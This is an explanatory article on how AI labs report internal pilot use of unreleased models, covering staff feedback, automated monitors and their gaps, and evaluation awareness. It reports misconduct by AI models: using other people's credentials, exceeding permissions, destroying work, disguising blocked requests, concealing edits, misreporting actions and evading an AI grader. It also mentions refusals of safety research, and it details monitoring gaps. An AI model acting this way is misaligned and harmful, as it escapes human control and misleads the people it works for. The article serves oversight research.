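# Observations from internal pilot use in frontier AI system cards

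## What internal pilot use is and where system cards report it

A system card is a document that an AI laboratory publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, how the model behaved and which safeguards surround it. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* lists the usual subjects as a model's safety, its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers and users intend) and its welfare. System cards have become long. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, lists sections up to page 41. The one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, goes up to page 148, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is more than 200 pages long.

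Most of that space goes to tests that the laboratory designed. Another source of information is internal pilot use, in which employees use an unreleased model for their ordinary work and the laboratory collects what they notice. In external pilot use, selected outside customers or partners use the model instead. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave internal pilot use its own heading in the Sonnet 4.5 card and has kept a similar heading in several cards since. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its staff's use of one unreleased model in a July 2026 post.

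### Snapshots and their first users

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes training in stages. The model first learns from a large body of text, and is then trained to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, partly through feedback from people and other AI systems. During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it tested six: an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, two release candidates, and the released model.

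Snapshots of the same model can differ a good deal. Some of the six did better on questions about biological and chemical weapons, others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Faults can also appear or disappear between snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that an early snapshot was seriously vulnerable to one technique for eliciting harmful answers, and that targeted changes reduced this vulnerability to slightly above the level of earlier models.

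Employees start using the model late in this process. Anthropic gave its staff several early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 during late-stage training, and more people used them over time. An observation from pilot use therefore describes the snapshot the employee was using. A fault they report may be gone by release, and earlier reports won't include faults that first appear in a later snapshot. Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also worked with an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5.

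Much of what staff do with these snapshots is agentic work, which Anthropic describes as a model running in a loop and using tools. These tools can include a command line or a browser. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model can read and edit files, run the code and use the output to choose its next step. During pilot use, an agent's mistake can directly alter the laboratory's own files and running systems, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does harm only if somebody acts on it.

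AI laboratories let employees use models first partly because employees find them useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits prerelease versions with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations (moves of existing software to a new technical basis) that would otherwise have been infeasible. Starting with employees also gives a laboratory more control, because it can watch a small group closely and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that test conditions will never match real use perfectly, so the company begins with limited, monitored use and widens access later.

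Real use also helps because a model may recognize when it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words. When Apollo Research tested the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, it found unambiguous references to being evaluated 58 percent of the time, against 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. It could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate of deception it measured. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real deployment even when its text gives no sign of it.

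Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that, for a later model, Anthropic offered internal pilot testing as part of its answer to the problem, along with simulated environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz was unsure whether to call that a mitigation. His doubt is reasonable, because pilot use does not make the tests harder to recognize. It does provide a second body of evidence to compare with the test results.

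### Three kinds of evidence

Laboratories use three kinds of evidence about how a model behaves, often within a few pages of each other in a system card, and each kind supports different conclusions.

Staff give the model real tasks that they need done. Anthropic's employees, for example, used several versions of Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, largely for ordinary engineering. The files, permissions and consequences are real, but nobody picked the tasks to bring out a particular fault, so a rare fault may never appear.

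Internal pilot use can include deliberate testing by staff. Before launching Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic instructed employees to spend at least an hour exploring the models and to report anything surprising. It collected more than 100 formal issues and a similar number of informal discussions. This kind of testing lets people follow hunches, which a fixed test doesn't allow. But because the employees were looking for problems, the number of issues they filed can't be used to estimate how often customers would encounter one.

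*Automated or simulated tests.* The best-known example in the Claude cards is the automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model questions another in simulated situations and a third scores the result. For the May 2025 version, researchers wrote 207 short instructions, each naming a behavior to investigate or a style of attack to try. An auditor model then conversed with the model under test, usually for 32 turns. The auditor could invent tools for that model to use, along with their output, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception and unexpected initiative. By September 2026, the audit covered thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

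Tests of this sort are good for comparing models, because every model can face the same situations, but they are poor guides to how often something happens in daily use. In one example, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39 percent. The difference between the two models is informative, but neither figure is the rate at which an employee with an ordinary task would see this behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, applied the same caution to its own tests of Sonnet 4.5 and treated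 only the differences between models as meaningful.

During the pilot use of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran an automated monitor over roughly 10 percent of the model's actions in Claude Code. Although the monitoring was automated, the results are evidence about real work rather than test results, because people had set the tasks for their own purposes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added scenarios modeled on real incidents to its alignment tests, but these are still simulations, however faithful.

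Some accounts mix internal use with evaluation. OpenAI presents its July 2026 post as lessons from internal use, but the first incident it describes happened during an internal evaluation, when the company gave the model a public benchmark for training a small language model in few steps. Anthropic says it released early Sonnet 4.5 snapshots to staff for "provisional internal use and evaluation". Readers who want to know how a model behaves in ordinary work have to check what the user was trying to do in each incident.

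### How the reporting grew

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card has a single remark on the subject, which concerns special-casing. The model sometimes wrote code that returned the answers particular tests expected instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic noted that "user testing" had not identified this behavior because it was infrequent in normal use and mostly followed repeated failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in records of the model's training. It is unclear from the remark whether the users were employees or customers.

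Three months later, the card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a section on staff testing, titled "Company-wide model testing exercise". Most of it covers the organized event, but one sentence adds that employees also piloted the models for ordinary work and could report concerns through similar channels. None of the reported issues raised a major new concern about alignment. Anthropic took this as "some weak assurance" that any remaining blind spots did not involve ordinary use in AI research and development.

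The emphasis moved to ordinary use in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Its section "Evidence from training and early use" has one heading for staff reports, which yielded hundreds of observations, and another for automated monitoring of Claude Code. Staff experience also appears in the May and September 2025 cards as a survey on internal use of the model, listed among the evaluations of its ability to carry out AI research.

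Anthropic reported pilot use earlier in its 2026 system cards than in the May 2025 card, which had put the staff exercise after the automated audits, among "further details". In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put reports from internal pilot use first under "Primary Behavioral Evidence", followed by an analysis of external pilot use. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has the same order and divides the material into casual reports and automated offline monitoring, which means automated review of records after the work is done. Anthropic used a similar division for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, Anthropic made pilot use a full section of the alignment assessment, before the review of training data.

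The accounts became more prominent but not longer. Judging by the page numbers in the contents lists, those for Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each take up about two pages. The heading also changed from "internal pilot use" in the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards to "pilot use" in the later ones, so readers can no longer tell from the heading alone whose use Anthropic means.

Two documents from the summer of 2026 differ in form from a system card. OpenAI's July 20 post covers one model, which the company does not name but identifies as the system that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The post recounts incidents and changes, including a pause in internal access, and has none of the standard parts of a system card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses several models together, including some unreleased ones, and has an appendix on how the company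 monitors internal use.

| Model | Date | Document | Heading or place | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic, system card | Remark under "Detection and Mitigation" | User testing; users not specified |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic, system card | "Company-wide model testing exercise" | Deliberate testing by staff; some real work |
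| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Anthropic, system card | "Reports from internal pilot use"; "Programmatic monitoring of pilot Claude Code use" | Real work; some deliberate testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic, system card | "Reports from internal pilot use"; "Analysis of external pilot use" | Real work by staff and by outside users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic, system card | "Reports from pilot use" | Real work: casual reports and offline monitoring |
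| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | Anthropic, system card | "Reports from pilot use" | Real work: casual reports and automated monitoring |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic, system card | "Reports from pilot use" | Real work: informal reports and monitoring |
| Unnamed long-running model | July 2026 | OpenAI, post | Whole post | Internal use; at least one internal evaluation |
| Mythos 5 and others | August 2026 | Anthropic, risk report | "Detailed description of internal usage monitoring" | Monitoring of internal use |
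| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic, launch announcement | Paragraph on performance | Work by unnamed early testers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic, launch announcement | Introduction | Real work by staff engineers |

Launch announcements call for more caution than system cards because companies write them to present a product and mostly select successes, such as the tester who used Opus 5.5 to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Concerns that employees file through an internal channel are a different sort of record, and they have mattered more since the newest release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Help Net Security reports that both models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior in real settings harder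 to predict. The company also draws on other evidence, including reviews of internal transcripts.

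## How staff reports and automated monitoring gather observations

Anthropic employees who see Claude do something strange during a task can easily report it with the thumbs-down button in the Claude app or in internal Slack channels for feedback. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which considers how that model might damage the company's systems or research, describes such reports as routine. A new model usually takes several days or weeks to become a common default inside the company, and employees are most inclined to report problems in their first few days with it. Casual reports are therefore better evidence about first impressions than about faults that take weeks of use to appear.

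### Reports from employees

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic held an organized testing event and gave staff roughly final versions of both models. The issues they filed therefore concerned something close to what customers would get, whereas pilot reports often concern earlier snapshots. Staff filed a hundred-odd formal issues, divided about evenly between the two models. They reported invented facts, excessive agreement with the user, mildly harmful answers and false statements about what a piece of code had output. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants, so outsiders cannot work out how much use produced these issues.

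For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked staff for reports at several points in late training and collected informal feedback throughout. This produced hundreds of observations, which the system card doesn't list or sort. Anthropic states that they raised many concerns and that it addresses these elsewhere in the card, but readers of those sections can't tell whether a concern came from an employee or a test.

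Later cards give themes instead of totals. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic combined internal and external feedback in one short list, which includes overconfidence on factual claims and a recurring habit of telling the user to go to bed. The Sonnet 5 card is more useful because it lists internal and external feedback separately. Both groups complained about unnecessary refusals and a cool tone, but only the external list includes occasional hallucinations and overeager workarounds when tools were deliberately unavailable, a difference Anthropic doesn't explain.

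In both cards, Anthropic adds that some of the feedback does not match its own measurements of related behavior, but it does not identify the mismatches. An employee may have generalized from one bad experience, or a test may measure something slightly different from what the employee complained about. Anthropic also found that none of the feedback was fully novel compared with past models, though a familiar fault could still have become more common.

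Employees have reason to watch less closely as models improve. The online post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's explanation in the Mythos Preview card that a more capable model often chooses methods an average user finds less intuitive, and that users can productively leave it alone for longer. Something similar had happened with Opus 4.6. Claude Code usually asks for approval before running a command that isn't on the user's allowed list, but Anthropic judged this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because employees see so many harmless commands that they grow less careful. Most users also let Claude Code make edits and run simple commands without asking.

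Staff surveys deal mainly with how useful a model is for research. Anthropic placed the Mythos Preview survey among its evaluations of autonomous work and followed it with examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers and engineers. The Opus 4.8 card has no survey heading and instead gives five examples of shortcomings, with labels such as "Fabrication" and "Ignored correction". Such examples are more informative about faults than a survey average would be.

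### The automated monitors

Automated monitoring can catch things that employees didn't notice or report. Anthropic ran a fairly simple monitor on a sample of Sonnet 4.5's actions, in which Claude Sonnet 4 checked the actions and then helped analyze the ones it flagged. It found a few security-sensitive actions, none of which Sonnet 4.5 had tried to hide. This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, since a monitor is more likely to catch actions that a model hasn't tried to hide.

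By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had added a supervisor model, Claude Opus 4.5, which checked for misaligned actions in at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90 percent of employees. It also read the earlier actions in the same session, as OpenAI's trajectory-level monitoring does, so it saw more than 10 percent of actions. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide.

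The supervisor raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded common kinds of false alarm, and a tool built on the same model summarized the remaining transcripts. A researcher in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. A person would learn of a strange action this way only if it was in the sample, was flagged, passed the filter and still looked strange in a summary.

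Anthropic measured the supervisor's recall, the share of planted bad sessions that it flagged. Recall was 91 percent on 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, 100 percent on 37 simple attack sessions from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98 percent on 46 from research trainees associated with Apollo Research. The supervisor also flagged all five real sessions that Anthropic had edited to include harmful actions. These are good scores for a first stage, but recall for the whole chain can't be higher and may be lower, since the next stage is a filter that Anthropic did not test.

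Testing of the monitoring system for Mythos Preview had a similar gap. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the system rather than the full system.

Claude Code monitoring is one of several layers, most of which appear in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). According to the Opus 4.6 report, employees review code before it enters shared codebases, and a Claude model checks whether each proposed change does what its author claims. Automatic tests check that new infrastructure code has not broken certain security rules. Research code reaches the main codebase less consistently, so the automatic checks cover less of it. The security team's systems are mainly meant to detect outside attackers and malicious employees, but they might also catch a misbehaving model. As of that report,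 they had detected no incident that could plausibly involve an AI system pursuing a seriously misaligned goal.

A flag or a report does not always lead to an investigation. Anthropic is more likely to assign a full team to a major problem, as it did for reward hacking, than to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would expose a misaligned model, and it expected them to catch blatant cases more reliably than subtle ones. A system card may therefore omit a fault that employees saw but judged too minor to pursue.

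### Coverage and flag rates

Anthropic has widened its monitoring with each model generation but has not reported the results in a consistent unit. For Mythos Preview, the third-party notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* list rates per completion, or single model output. Monitoring found the model getting around restrictions and giving its helper agents excessive permissions, each in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. It found clearly dishonest behavior and unauthorized data transfers each in fewer than 1 in 500,000.

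| Model | What the monitoring covered | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 10% of actions in Claude Code | Security-sensitive actions "very rarely"; no figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | About 10,000 flags a week, including false alarms |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, reviewed offline | Below 0.01% or 0.0002% of completions, depending on the behavior |
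| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most internal traffic, including evaluations | Below 0.01% of completions for attempts to bypass a network restriction |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Internal use, mostly evaluations | Rare attempts of the same kind; no figure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal deployment | Rare workarounds; no figure |

The 10,000 weekly flags for Opus 4.6 don't show that it behaved worse than later models, because they include false alarms and Anthropic didn't report the total number of actions. The percentages for later models look tiny partly because one agentic task can involve a great many completions. The share of tasks in which something went wrong would be higher and more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a model unattended.

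Since Opus 4.8, the figures have also mixed different kinds of evidence. Anthropic monitored both ordinary work and evaluation transcripts for that model, and the attempts to bypass a network restriction happened during evaluations. The 0.01 percent figure therefore isn't a rate for employees' ordinary work, although it appears under a heading about pilot use. Anthropic considered the worst behavior it saw from Opus 4.8 less concerning than the worst from Mythos Preview, but noted that employees had used Opus 4.8 less before release, which may explain some of the difference.

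Anthropic acknowledged that staff had used Sonnet 5 so little outside evaluations that monitoring was less informative than usual. Anthropic noted rare cases in its summary of the Mythos 5.1 alignment assessment, among the results of simulated audits.

Agents that run outside Claude Code have been harder to monitor. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, only some of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes, and employees occasionally ran small prototypes without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced in August 2026 that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August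 report, lists among that report's disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Real work and evaluation awareness

Real work should give a model less reason to think it is being tested, and Anthropic relied on this in the Sonnet 4.5 card. The UK AI Security Institute had found that a snapshot of the model mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, in 16.6 percent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, its behavior should get worse where it didn't suspect one. Anthropic compared late-stage training, evaluations, and internal and external pilot use, and found no significant disagreement on most of the behaviors it had studied.

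Anthropic made a broader version of this argument when it assessed Opus 4.6. It reasoned that if its training tended to produce models that deceive their testers, it would expect at least some models to behave differently once they were confident they had been deployed. It had seen no such change in Opus 4.5. Anthropic conceded that this evidence could not by itself rule out a model that consistently evades detection everywhere.

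The closest thing to a counterexample came from the UK AI Security Institute, which found in testing that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused certain AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic had not noticed this and found such refusals rare in ordinary use.

The argument depends on models finding real work more realistic than tests, and Anthropic checked this with Opus 4.8. It showed the model transcripts from its automated behavioral audit and from 89 real Claude Code sessions by employees, and asked at the end of each how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated conversations from the real sessions. It had more trouble with audits that continued a real session inside a working copy of Claude Code, where almost all of the text was genuine. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data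 from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7.

These results support the case for pilot use, since the employees' sessions looked more real to the model. They also make the tests less trustworthy. Anthropic called its finding concerning because the simulated conversations are its best tool for predicting behavior in many high-stakes settings, including some where it has no real data.

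Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic counted pilot testing as part of its answer to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. For this particular result, though, Anthropic gave three other reasons for reassurance. The model had only judged some transcripts less realistic than others, which does not mean it found them implausible. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its behavior changed only modestly. A closer study of the internals of Mythos Preview had also found no hidden reasoning about evaluation in most interactions.

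Those were sensible places to look, because pilot use can't settle the question on its own. A model may believe a task is real and still infer that someone reviews its work, especially if it is editing Anthropic's own code. Anthropic also warned that a malicious model could easily give misleading answers when asked how realistic a transcript seemed.

The comparison with pilot use was weakest for Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's most realistic test of misalignment and misuse, the model voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 6 percent of runs, significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real internal use. Staff had done little ordinary work with the model, so there was less real behavior than usual to compare with those tests.

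Pilot use adds more than realism. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviors of Mythos Preview emerged only during monitored internal use, after the model had passed a 24-hour alignment review. Anthropic had found long tasks with network access hard to test in advance. Employees may have uncovered those behaviors by giving the model longer and more varied work, whether or not it had suspected it was being tested during the review.

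### Claude models as monitors

In the monitoring that Anthropic described for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, one Claude model checked another. Related models may share a blind spot. If both have learned that some shortcut is acceptable, the monitor will not flag it. A monitor could also deliberately ignore bad behavior, though nothing Anthropic has reported suggests this has happened.

Anthropic gives two reasons for trusting these models as evaluators and monitors. People spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and Opus 4.5, which supervised Opus 4.6, had behaved as expected in deployment. The second reason is partly circular because Anthropic learns how its models behave in deployment partly from monitoring by other Claude models, though employees and customers also report what they see.

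The planted attack sessions are a better test for blind spots, because the testers already knew which sessions were bad. But older Claude models had generated some of the test material, and a newer model may find subtler ways to misbehave. Monitoring of Opus 4.8 found a related problem. In very rare cases, the model tried to get past an AI grader that was checking its work. An automated system caught those attempts, but they show that a model can treat an AI overseer as an obstacle to finishing its task.

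Using judges from other companies reduces the dependence on Claude. For one set of simulated tests reported in the Opus 4.8 card, the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that maintains an open-source auditing tool, averaged scores from Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 still did better than other publicly available models on nearly every measure, so its good results in simulation do not depend only on Claude judges. Applying this method to employees' sessions would presumably mean showing Anthropic's internal code to a competitor's model.

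A more practical check is to have people read sessions that the monitor did not flag. Anthropic says people audit a small subset of internal Claude Code use, but it does not separately report what those audits found or how often auditors caught something the monitor had missed.

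## Overeager actions during ordinary work

Staff reports and automated monitoring have revealed the same kind of fault in several successive Claude models. The model completes a task, or tries to, by taking a step the user did not authorize. Anthropic calls such actions overeager or "overly agentic", and the worst of them reckless.

An incident from the pilot use of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this usually happens. A user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to add code to a shared project) on the hosting site GitHub, but the model couldn't because it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, which works much like a password, and used it. Anthropic reports that the model was aware the token belonged to somebody else.

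Many of the other incidents follow the same pattern. While working on a user's task, the model meets an obstacle and looks for a way around it. It finds access that nobody gave it for this purpose and uses it without asking. The obstacle is often mundane. When Anthropic monitored staff use of Claude Mythos Preview, attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or a bug kept it from working normally.

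It isn't always obvious what a user has authorized. Another Opus 4.6 task required searching Anthropic's internal knowledge base, but the model had no tool for that. It had intentionally been given broad permissions on the computer where it was running, and it found a token there for Slack, the company's chat service. It used the token to question a knowledge-base bot in a public channel from the user's account. Those permissions might arguably have covered reading whatever was stored on the computer, but they didn't obviously cover posting under the user's name in front of colleagues.

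In some incidents, the model used only its own access and had permission to act, but it did far more than the user wanted. For instance, it shut down a whole group of programs to get rid of one.

### Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6

The incidents in the Sonnet 4.5 card are mild. Anthropic found that during real engineering work, snapshots of the model very rarely wrote code with weaker security settings than intended, or pushed changes to an internal deployment (software already running inside the company) without being explicitly asked to. Anthropic reported no concealment, mentioned no resulting damage and saw no increase in concerning behavior over earlier models.

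Staff reported more overeager actions by Opus 4.6. In one case, the model used a feature of an internal tool in a way the tool clearly did not support, by turning on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. The model had to write out that name, so it can't have missed the warning. Another time, it judged that a process it had started was broken and shut down every process on the system belonging to the current user. It also took aggressive action in a code repository and destroyed changes a user had already made.

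Anthropic gives no rate for these incidents, only "at times" and "occasionally". It also doesn't link any of them to a particular snapshot, so readers can't tell whether the released model would have done the same. The automated monitor detected more of the same behavior, as well as occasional cases where the model chose overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. A small group of outside customers with earlier versions reported that the model was surprisingly, and sometimes undesirably, thorough and resourceful. Anthropic saw no sign of systematic deception and considered Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy in internal use as Opus 4.5.

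Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally less capable model released later the same month, also took overeager actions. When a user asked it to fetch Slack messages, it searched the file system for credentials that would give it access. In another task, it disabled the checks on code formatting. Anthropic found these incidents similar in kind to those with Opus 4.6, though the worst were less concerning. It said the difference could reflect better behavior or less internal use, but did not say which was more likely. The second explanation is plausible because more use tends to reveal worse incidents, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

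### Claude Mythos Preview

The most serious incidents in the cards involved early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which first became available to staff on February 24, 2026. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes.

In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that was running on a server and no longer producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that also stopped every similar evaluation other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. In another, the model posted code-related material it had prepared for an employee on a public GitHub page, against the employee's wishes. Both incidents happened during real work and caused real damage. Anthropic describes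 the lost evaluations as costly but gives no figure.

The public posting was part of a wider pattern. Monitoring showed that early versions and the final model very occasionally used outside services to show employees confidential information on web pages that people outside the company could also open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in the transcripts and later added automated filters against such transfers.

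The best-known Mythos incident happened in a test. A simulated user put an early version in a secured sandbox and told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model did both, gaining broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. The model then went beyond its instructions by posting details of its method on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

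The escape is therefore evidence of what the model could do, while only the posting is evidence of overeagerness. Anthropic also noted that the sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model, and that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any internal company system.

Early versions also sometimes hid what they had done, a behavior staff had not reported with Opus 4.6. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not show up in the project's history. In another, an automated safety check blocked it from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same request, but another check stopped it.

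Another user had limited the model to read-only actions. The model needed a fact that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, so it tried to post one and labeled the command as a dry run that would post nothing. After the system refused the command, the model claimed it had been an accident. Early versions that were asked to find security flaws in software also sometimes inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones. They did this inside a sandbox, and Anthropic never saw a model try to make such changes to software in actual use.

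Anthropic gives two accounts of what may be a single case of a leaked answer. In the summary of incidents, the model obtains the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, tries to solve the question independently, and reasons that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. In the detailed analysis, the model finds the answer through a search that was accidentally too broad, then submits the leaked number with a deliberately widened margin of error. If this is one case, the accounts differ on whether the model used the leaked number, which matters a good deal to how dishonest it was. In both accounts, the model did not tell the user that it had seen the answer.

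Anthropic reports that early versions took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. It warned that the rate could be higher in settings with more obvious opportunities for concealment. As with Sonnet 4.5, the count excludes anything the model hid successfully.

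The final version still had a milder form of the problem. The clearest theme in staff feedback was that the model kept working on a task when it met obstacles that called for waiting for a person. Anthropic did not see the severe misbehavior of the earlier versions, but it said the tendency had not completely disappeared. It urged outside users not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. Outside partners who used the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents.

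| Version | Setting | Main harm reported | Concealment | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, several snapshots | Real work | None | None in the instances caught | "Very rarely" |
| Opus 4.6, several snapshots | Real work | A user's changes lost; a user's processes stopped | None reported | "At times"; "occasionally" |
| Sonnet 4.6, several snapshots | Real work | Formatting checks disabled | None reported | "Occasional" |
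| Mythos Preview, early versions | Real work | Other users' evaluations stopped; internal material made public | Rare cover-ups | A few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Sandbox test with a simulated user | Details of the escape on public websites | None reported; the model notified the researcher, as asked | One incident |
| Mythos Preview, final version | Real work | No severe incident of the earlier kind | No clear case | Persistence the clearest theme in staff feedback |

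In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. But outside users of Claude Sonnet 5 complained about overeager workarounds, which suggests that the old pattern of meeting an obstacle during a task and working around it had not gone away.

### Tests of overeager computer use

Early anecdotes about Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to build new tests for overeager behavior. One test covers computer use, in which the model operates ordinary graphical programs by looking at windows and clicking, much as a person would.

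The researchers gave the model a task and altered the environment so that the intended solution was impossible. They also planted a shortcut that was obviously off limits, such as credentials that would open a login page. They separately measured whether the model took the shortcut and whether it found some other workaround without asking the user. Anthropic calls the second behavior over-eagerness and measures it as the share of attempts in which the model got around the problem by going outside the task. The researchers ran the test with neutral instructions, with instructions that encouraged such behavior, and with instructions that discouraged it.

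Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the planted shortcut, but it frequently improvised. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to label an issue (an entry in a list of bugs and requests) in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to label. In each case, a user who glanced at the result might have thought the task was done. The fake email is more worrying because the recipient would have had no reason to doubt it.

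Sonnet 4.6 took the same test and, with neutral instructions, was substantially more overeager than earlier models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic found its workarounds similar in kind to theirs and no more concerning. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differed most in how they responded to instructions. Telling Sonnet 4.6 not to take such steps easily reduced the behavior, while Opus 4.6 kept improvising even when its instructions actively discouraged it. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the safer of the two here only if the person setting it up writes careful instructions.

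Anthropic found that prompting could correct some of Opus 4.6's excess initiative in agentic coding, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. There was no equivalent remedy for graphical computer use.

Anthropic used an updated version of the computer-use test for Mythos Preview. The model was less overeager than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 by default, and it responded better to instructions. When an issue was missing, it still sometimes created one so that it could add the label the user had asked for.

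Tests and staff use can suggest opposite conclusions about a model. In more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions such as overwriting a teammate's work, but during the pilot it destroyed a user's changes. Both findings can be true because a model can improve on average and still occasionally do serious damage, although a reader who saw only the test score would have expected less trouble.

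Anthropic saw the same thing with Mythos Preview on a larger scale. The company designed a new test in which the model takes over a partly finished task under time pressure, with nobody to consult, and the task is hard to complete without side effects. Another AI model simulates the results of each action. The final version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3 percent of the time and gave up without properly looking for a safe alternative 0.5 percent of the time. Counting both matters because a model could otherwise score perfectly by refusing to do anything.

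Another test used records of real Claude Code sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic's researchers cut each record off just before that action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the records came from. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though a destructive action had come next in every original session. Chance evidently plays a large part in these incidents, so an employee who tries to reproduce one may well fail.

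### Zeal for the task or hidden goals

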